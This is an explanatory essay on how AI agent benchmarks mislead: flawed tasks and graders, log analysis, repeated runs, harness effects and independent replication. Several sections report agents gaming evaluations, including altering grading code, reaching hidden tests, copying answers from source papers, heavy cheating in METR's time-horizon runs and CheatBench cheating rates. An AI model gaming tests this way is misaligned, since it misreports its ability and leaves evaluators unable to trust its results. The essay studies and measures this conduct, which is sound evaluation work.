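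Suppose the task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Rome. If the site always lists the cheapest fare first, an agent that picks the first fare will succeed without comparing prices, so the task is not a valid test of price comparison. If the grader checks only that a reservation exists, an agent can pass with the most expensive fare, which is a flaw in the grader rather than the task. A good agent can also fail because the site goes down during the test, or because the grader accepts only "Rome Fiumicino" when the agent correctly reports "FCO".

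### Faults in popular benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had weaknesses in how their designers reported them. The faults made scores wrong by up to 100% in relative terms, and not always in the agents' favour:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | empty replies count as successes on some tasks | an agent that does nothing scores 38% |
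| SWE-Lancer (building software features) | agents can reach the tests that grade them | an agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | the tests cover too few kinds of input | about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

On TAU-bench Airline, the benchmark whose leaderboard Liu corrected, 38% of the tasks have no permitted solution. For instance, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. On these tasks the grader checks only that the database stays the same, so an agent that sends only empty replies passes all of them. That agent scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%.

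Refusing an improper change is part of an airline agent's job, so these tasks belong in the test, but the grader scores a considered refusal and silence the same. An overall score of 50% could come from an agent that passes half the refusal tasks and half the permitted requests, or from one that refuses whenever it should but completes only 12 of every 62 permitted requests, about 19%. Readers can spot the problem if designers publish the score of an agent that does nothing, and Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting suitable baselines with every result.

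They also repaired CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable websites. For one kind of attack, its grader had accepted signs of an attempt as proof of success. The repairs cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Much of the checklist is ordinary care. Designers should run a known solution through the grader, keep the answers where agents can't reach them, and examine odd results in early trials. Easy tasks that agents fail may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard tasks, those may have a shortcut. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science, follows the checklist closely. One agent does the work, a second scores it on held-out data with standard code, and a third checks every log for attempts to game the score.

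### What the logs add

An agent that understands a software fault and one that copies someone else's repair can both pass a test, and grading only the outcome won't distinguish them. A reviewer can tell them apart if the logs show one agent tracing the fault and the other opening the answer.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which reading the logs changed how a score should be interpreted. Some agents had altered the code that graded them. Others scored too low because they lacked a tool or refused the task, and a scoring bug in one of METR's test suites understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

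In a case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on TAU-bench Airline. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They then used language models to judge from the logs whether runs deserved to pass, and checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks contained errors. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. The agents' average chance of succeeding at a task five times out of five was 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the 25 sound ones.

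Those averages imply that agents had only about a 1.6% chance of passing the faulty tasks. Removing tasks that agents fail always raises the average, so the doubling is only as convincing as the evidence that the tasks were faulty. Kirgis and colleagues started from low-scoring tasks, which makes it more likely that they removed some that were merely hard. But they later learned that another group had already found many of the same errors, which is good evidence that most of the errors are real. The same benchmark therefore scores an agent that does nothing too high and agents that can do the job too low, because some of its tasks are too easy to pass and others are nearly impossible.

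The logs also showed a weakness that wasn't apparent from the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly, but on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant something the policy forbade. That difference would matter more to an airline choosing between them than a few points on the benchmark.

An agent that passes by an unforeseen route has shown that it can get past this grader, but not that it will fix a customer's next fault, when there may be no answer to copy. The objection that results are what count therefore holds only for the narrower claim. Designers should build better benchmarks, but people would still need to read logs because, as Kirgis and colleagues argue, nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Reading logs is useful even when nobody suspects the agent. *Seven simple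 steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes it as quality control, a way to find out whether an evaluation worked as intended.

### When a shortcut changes the score

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three steps by which a shortcut can inflate a score: the test makes the shortcut available, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. The score is still valid if an agent opens a file of answers but submits its own work, and copying an answer doesn't inflate the score if the grader fails it. A score can also be misleading without any trick by the agent, as on one benchmark where the grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

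Shao and colleagues call a test's protocol valid if an agent cannot pass without the ability the test is meant to measure. This standard does not depend on whether the agent broke a rule. The problems in Frontier Science, for example, come from published papers, and agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. Even if the rules allow searching, the score then measures the ability to find a paper rather than solve the problem.

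The researchers used a language model as a judge to audit 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, two models passed 494 of 960 attempts, and the judge found misleading credit in 331 of the passes, or 67%. If all 331 would otherwise have failed, the pass rate falls from 51% to 17%. The pass rate without shortcuts is probably between those figures, since the models might have solved some of the problems without the paper. Frontier Science was an extreme case. Only AutoLab came close, with misleading credit in 24 of 36 logs, and the judge found none in five of the samples. Several samples consisted of runs that the researchers had already picked out as suspicious, so their rates don't measure how common shortcuts are on those benchmarks.

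Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without the shortcut in five cases. The shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score, on a scale of 0 to 1. These cases were not a random sample, so they show how large the distortion can be but not how large it usually is.

The judge makes mistakes too. On 53 Frontier Science logs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions, so about 94% of its flags were right. That share would fall to about 19% if only 5% of runs involved copying and the judge's error rates stayed the same. Twelve honest solutions are too few to estimate precisely how often it wrongly flags honest work, and it made no mistakes on 21 labelled logs from another benchmark. Still, where shortcuts are rare, a person should check each flag before anyone concludes that the run involved cheating.

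### Three time horizons for one model

METR summarises how well agents handle software tasks in a single figure, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can keep working. METR estimates it from an agent's results on over a hundred tasks of different lengths.

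In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
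|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 30-hour tasks, solving four honestly, failing three and cheating on the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester drops the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% time horizon is therefore below 30 hours under the first rule and above 30 hours under the other two.

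Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because the agent gets no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. Leaving out runs with cheating amounts to assuming that the agent would have done as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting cheating as success measures whether the agent can obtain a pass by any means, which is a real ability but not the one METR set out to test.

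METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high, because any cheating METR missed counts as success. METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so the same model might have cheated more or less often under other instructions.

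METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable judgement, but the trend is not evidence about this model, and the other scores came from its developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

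The difficulty has continued since that model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the range that METR can measure, but testers still have to decide how to count runs in which the agent cheated.

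Cheating can also distort comparisons between models, because some cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 had 39% and Grok had 78%. If a grader misses the cheating, a model that cheats often can outscore a more capable one that doesn't. These rates may not carry over to other tests. One of the CheatBench researchers said that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

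### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

Errors in tasks can distort scores as much as cheating can. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks that it had proposed to replace SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests required things that the description never mentioned, so correct work could fail. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete work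 could pass. Some descriptions also pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour.

The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI's counts are right, at least 8 to 14 points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks, because sound tasks make up at most 72.6% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. Some of these passes may be correct solutions to badly described tasks, but others may be incomplete repairs that weak tests failed to catch, or solutions that the model remembered or copied. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

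A developer has an obvious motive to blame a test for its model's failures, so OpenAI's audit is more credible for also reporting faults that let models pass too easily. Its engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the review led by agents. Using agents to find bad tests costs less, but here they missed many of the tests that inflate scores.

### Would maintainers accept the work?

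Even a sound set of tests checks only part of what a software project needs. A maintainer also reads a patch (a proposed change to the code) before deciding whether to merge it. METR (2026) measured how often maintainers would accept patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written for 95 tasks by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

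After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which by itself could put the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, substantial even at the low end.

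The meaning of a rejection depends on the maintainer's reason. If the patch didn't fix the fault or broke other code, the tests passed a wrong solution. If the maintainer objected to the patch's style, the agent may well have fixed the fault, and the rejection is evidence only against the broader claim that the agent can produce work a project would use. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, and tests of whether the code works would not reveal that difference.

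METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the style problems. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. METR found weak evidence that acceptance had risen more slowly than test scores, but this evidence disappeared when it counted only the models that led the field at their release.

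### Errors in both directions

A benchmark can have lenient tests and strict tests at once, and the errors may cancel in the total. Suppose an agent really solves a fraction c of the tasks, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction x of its failures and wrongly fails a fraction y of its solutions. Its score is

c(1 − y) + (1 − c)x.

If an agent solves 60% of the tasks, and the grader passes 15% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, the score is 54% + 6% = 60%. This matches the agent's true success rate, although a tenth of the passes are wrong solutions. With the same grader, an agent that solves 90% scores 82.5% and one that solves 20% scores 30%, so a true difference of 70 points shrinks to 52.5.

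Strict tests also account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the tests for 15 of them reject all correct work. An agent that scores 40% fails 60 tasks, so those 15 make up a quarter of its failures. For an agent that scores 80%, they make up three quarters.

The same effect may explain why METR and OpenAI reached such different results on SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers also looked at some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected valid work. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 19%. OpenAI found overly strict tests far more often, but its audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble solving, and a task whose tests reject correct work is very likely to be in that group.

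## Repeated runs and reproducibility

Reproduction means running the same agent on the same tasks in the same set-up to see whether the result recurs. It is a weaker check than a test by outsiders with their own set-up, and it won't expose a faulty grader, because the same fault affects every run. But a result that doesn't recur even under the original conditions is poor evidence of what will happen under others. If an agent books 80 of 100 flights correctly on Monday and 65 of the same 100 on Tuesday, its developer can't simply claim a success rate of 80%.

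### What a tester has to hold fixed

The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. For an agent the list is longer:

| Condition | What to record | What a change could do to a flight-booking test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact version and the company serving it | a different model may answer under the same name |
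| Scaffold | release number and any modifications | an update may add a ready-made procedure for airline sites |
| Harness | what it passes on between steps | the agent may lose its notes on fares it has already compared |
| Prompts | full text, including standing instructions | "ask before paying" may stop every run at checkout |
| Tools | browser, search, code and network access | an agent without a calendar may pick the wrong date |
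| Budget | reasoning effort and limits on steps, time and money | the run may end before the payment page |
| Number of runs | runs per task, including discarded ones | the best of three may pass for a single attempt |
| Grader | its rules and, if it is a model, its version and prompt | a stricter grader may also check the passenger's name |

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) give most of this information in *ShellBench*. They tested twelve models in five scaffolds (which they call harnesses) and list each scaffold's exact release, the models' identifiers and effort levels, and the dates of the runs. They did not test DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Hermes scaffold because they could not restrict Hermes's requests to DeepSeek's servers without modifying the scaffold.

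That precaution is worthwhile because a service reselling access to many models could supply different quantizations of a model under one name, as Kapoor and colleagues found in their leaderboard study. Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and can change its answers.

### Why results vary anyway

A language model usually picks each token at random, with more likely tokens having a higher chance. An agent booking travel may therefore choose a different date filter at its third step in one run, see different fares, and spend the next forty steps differently. Testers can set a model to always pick the most likely token, but some variation remains. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many customers' requests together, and they group them differently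 as the load changes, which can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this rounding difference can change which one the model picks. A busy server can also slow an agent down until it runs out of time.

The task itself can change too, as when fares sell out or airlines redesign their sites. According to Snorkel AI, the second version of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, dropped a task that involved downloading a YouTube video because YouTube kept changing its protections against bots. Frozen copies of websites avoid this problem, but they can't show how an agent copes with a site that changes.

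Sometimes nobody can rerun the original agent because a company has withdrawn the model or changed how other software connects to it. Kapoor and colleagues report that several scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed a setting from its o3 and o4-mini models. If the testers kept the logs, outsiders can still check the old grading, but they can't find out whether the agent would succeed again.

### Error bars

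Error bars show how far a score might differ on another sample of tasks. If an agent scores 60% on 100 independent tasks, the formula given earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 70%.

Running each of 100 tasks three times produces 300 results, but they still come from only 100 tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always solves the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40, so repeating its runs adds no information and the standard error of its success rate stays at 4.9 percentage points. The other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run, so its standard error falls to 2.8 points, the same as if it had run 300 different tasks once.

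Most agents fall somewhere in between. Let B be the variance of the agent's success rate from task to task, and W the average variance between runs of one task. With k runs of each of n tasks, the standard error is

√((B + W/k)/n).

Extra runs of the same task reduce only the W/k part, while extra tasks reduce both parts. So a tester who can do 300 runs and wants to know the average success rate should prefer 300 different tasks to 100 tasks repeated three times. Repeated runs are still necessary to learn whether the agent is steady or erratic.

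Comparisons are more precise when both agents attempt the same tasks, because hard tasks lower both scores. Suppose two agents get the same result on 90 of 100 tasks, and of the other ten, one agent solves six and the other solves the remaining four. The first agent leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.2. If each agent attempted a separate set of 100 tasks and succeeded about 60% of the time, the standard error would be nearly 7 points. The 2-point lead is smaller than either standard error, so it is very weak evidence that the first agent is better.

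### At least once or every time

Benchmarks often report the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs, written pass@k, or the share it solves in all k runs, written pass^k. The notation is easy to misread, and the two figures can be far apart:

| Result | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| success in a single run | 60% | 60% |
| at least one success in three runs | 60% | 94% |
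| success in all three runs | 60% | 22% |

An erratic agent, whose results on the same task vary between runs, is the better choice if someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. A steady agent, whose results are consistent, is better for unsupervised work such as changing bookings overnight, provided the business knows which tasks it can do.

Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that the best set-up on MacAgentBench, a benchmark of 676 tasks on Apple computers, solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four runs but only 58.6% in all four. A script grades each run by inspecting the files and settings that the agent leaves behind. Because the script always gives the same result for the same files and settings, the inconsistency came from the agent or its surroundings rather than from the grading.

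### Three attempts at everyday tasks

ShellBench, published in November 2026, has 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests that people made to AI assistants. One task is to choose a restaurant for four friends from a folder of emails, chat logs and saved web pages. Each agent attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs.

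GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its runs. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times, so its results were mixed on about a quarter of tasks. If it had had the same 62.5% chance on every task, it would have passed only 24% of them all three times. It was therefore much closer to an agent that passes the same tasks every time than to one that is equally likely to pass any task.

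The 48.8% is an average over the five scaffolds. Astra passed 54.7% of tasks all three times in Codex, but only 37.7% in Claude Code. Three successes are also a short record, because an agent with an 80% chance of passing a task will pass it three times in a row about half the time, but ten times in a row only about 11% of the time.

*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), an article on the benchmark, reported that Astra's accuracy was 75% in one test and dropped to 49% when the test was repeated two more times. The second figure is lower because it counts only tasks that Astra passed on every attempt, while the first counts tasks it passed at least once, not because Astra got worse with repetition.

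Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks against checklists, and a run passed only if it met every item. In a separate check, an automated judge graded 40 unchanged submissions more than once, and six received both a pass and a fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the models under test, and Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds. Both facts are reasons for outsiders to regrade a sample, though neither shows bias.

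The order of the leading models depended on the scaffold. These are their pass rates in single runs:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |

Many of these differences are too small to matter, but Astra's move from 4.3 points ahead of Fable in Pi to 7.6 points behind it in Claude Code is harder to dismiss. The standard deviation between rounds of attempts was at most 1.8 points for the four combinations of model and scaffold, so the reversal is probably real for these 100 tasks, though it might be smaller on others. A company choosing between the two models should test them in the scaffold it plans to use.

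Average pass rates on ShellBench ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds. A buyer can rely on ShellBench to tell a strong model from a weak one whichever scaffold they use, but not to choose the best of three models whose averages differ by 1.1 points.

The grading rules also affected the rankings. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right place, but 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine runs in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the runs without the criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first among the scaffolds. Only 0.2 points had separated the top four, so even a small change in scores could reorder them.

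### Reliability and accuracy

An average score says little about whether an agent behaves predictably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it keeps working when a tool fails, a data field changes its name or a user rewords the request.
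- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks a constraint, and how serious the consequences are.

They measured these with twelve metrics. The one closest to repeated success is outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the metric averages this over all tasks. An agent that always gets the same result scores 1, even if it always fails, and one that succeeds exactly half the time scores 0. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.04. Robustness is a ratio. If a flight agent succeeds on 80% of requests as first worded and on 60% after rewording, it scores 0.75.

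Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. The leading developers' models had similar reliability. A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become correspondingly safer to run unsupervised.

The size of this lag depends on how Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability. They average consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is an average of three parts: outcomes, the sequence of actions, and the use of time and money. Getting the same outcome each time therefore makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent that books the right flight every time, but through different steps and at different cost, loses points for variation that many travellers wouldn't care about. Rabanser and colleagues accept that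 users may want other weights. They leave safety out of the average because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Outcome consistency also takes many runs to estimate well. With only three runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.36 on average instead of 0.04, because three results often agree by luck. The metric also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, so very high accuracy guarantees high outcome consistency. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, and later models may have narrowed the lag.

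### What repetition costs

Testers often run each task once because more runs are expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from Kapoor and colleagues, cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours by running agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, and it records the tokens and cost of every run. The average cost of running one agent through a benchmark ranged from $13 to over $450 across the nine benchmarks, and the most expensive was a test of web navigation. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on that test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Ten repetitions at that price would cost $200,000, five times what they spent on the whole study.

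The most expensive model was among the agents with the best accuracy for a given budget on only one of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks. On the web navigation test, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by two points. A buyer who saw only the accuracy might pay nine times as much for almost the same accuracy. Dollar figures date quickly. The price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, so the leaderboard also reports token counts, which readers can convert at current prices.

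In 21 of 36 comparisons on the leaderboard, accuracy was equal or lower at the higher reasoning-effort setting. A fair coin would land heads at least 21 times in 36 tosses about 20% of the time, so this is weak evidence for the leaderboard's best-known finding, that more reasoning effort usually lowers accuracy. It shows only that extra effort did not reliably help. For Anthropic's models, the high setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

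ShellBench found the opposite pattern. Eleven of its twelve models scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, by up to 19.1 points, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored lower. The models in the leaderboard study date from 2025 or earlier, which may explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a score is hard to reproduce if the effort setting isn't reported.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

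A harness can change a score far more than effort usually does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation in which agents play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. They have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions they need with the number people need. On the day in September 2026 when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two headline scores for it on the same unpublished tasks, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full results and the cost of each test, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

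| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation grows too long, the adapter replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the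 Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had objected to ARC Prize's official harness weeks before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also no longer had access to its oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its own products do.

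ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between developers. It also argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines such an intelligence as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them clearly.

Each side is right about a different claim. The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra plays these games almost perfectly with memory features that any developer can use. Someone building a product on Astra would learn little from a test that switched those features off. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models that used the same interface. That comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning,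 but it doesn't mix differences between models with differences between harnesses.

Many reports made the mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and notes that TNW's own coverage had also paired the two scores. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement. Astra is also not the only model to play almost perfectly with a suitable harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

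OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. That score is the highest of the six Provider Adapter results and came from the high setting, not the maximum. ARC Prize doesn't report error bars or the number of runs, so the differences among those six results may be due to chance. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few points of noise. The typical result of about 98% would be a safer summary than 99.9%, although a few points of noise can't explain the 37-point gap between the harnesses.

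Neither score shows whether Astra is a general intelligence. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in capability but declines to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems people deal with.

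## Independent replication

Independent replication is a new test of a claim by people who do not answer to the claimant, using their own set-up or tasks. Repeating a test in the same set-up shows whether the result recurs, but not whether a quirk of the set-up produced it. Scientists make a similar distinction. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) uses "reproduction" for checking a finding with the original data and methods, and "replication" for testing it on new data.

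Suppose a developer reports that its agent booked 80 of 100 requested flights. If an airline reruns those requests and gets the same 80 bookings, it has reproduced the score. If it writes 100 requests of its own, checks the reservations itself and again counts about 80, it has replicated the claim that the agent handles four requests in five. The second result is stronger evidence, because tuning to the original requests or a lenient grader could explain the first.

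### Five questions about independence

A tester can be independent of a developer in some respects and not in others. It helps to ask who chose the tasks, who ran the agent, who graded the runs, who paid, and who decided whether to publish. Here are the answers for a developer's own score, a commissioned test and a test that an outside team undertook on its own initiative:

| Question | OpenAI's first score for o3 | Epoch AI's test of Grok 4 | Answer.AI's test of Devin |
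|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks? | OpenAI, from a benchmark it had commissioned | Epoch AI | Answer.AI's staff |
| Who ran the agent? | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Answer.AI's staff |
| Who graded the runs? | OpenAI | Epoch AI | the same staff |
| Who paid? | OpenAI | xAI, Grok's developer | Answer.AI |
| Who decided on publication? | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Answer.AI |

When a developer controls all five, outsiders can't tell why a score changes. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. On one test, the post listed the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as 87.8% in the early afternoon, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. OpenAI had said adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, but these changes came after publication.

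Developers also have a stake in their rivals' scores. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives two sets of figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line task set. OpenAI reported 88.8% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol and 84.3% for Claude Mythos 5, a lead of 4.5 points. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Anthropic's harness, which would cut the lead to 0.8 points, although this comparison uses scores from two different harnesses.

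Payment by the developer is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove bias. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses the payment and says that Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes results regardless of performance. On the hardest problems, Grok 4 solved one out of 48 (2%). xAI is unlikely to have wanted that result released, so its release is good evidence that Epoch AI was free to publish. That freedom matters because a developer that can suppress bad results can commission several tests and release only the best.

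### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3 on FrontierMath was just over 25%. Epoch AI's own result, published on 18 April 2025, was about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

The two tests differed in at least four ways. The first was computing power. According to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more work on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's later result.

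The model had changed too. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness. ARC Prize's tests support this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version did significantly worse on reasoning puzzles than the December preview.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold. Epoch's limit on the text each attempt could use may have reduced o3's performance, since Epoch raised that limit tenfold in November 2025 after newer models kept exceeding it.

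Finally, the problems differed. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180, while Epoch AI used 290. Solving 10% of Epoch AI's set means o3 solved about 29 problems. If that set included all 180 early problems and every one of o3's successes was among them, o3 would have scored 29/180, or 16%, on the early set. The choice of problems could therefore explain at most about 6 points of the 15-point gap.

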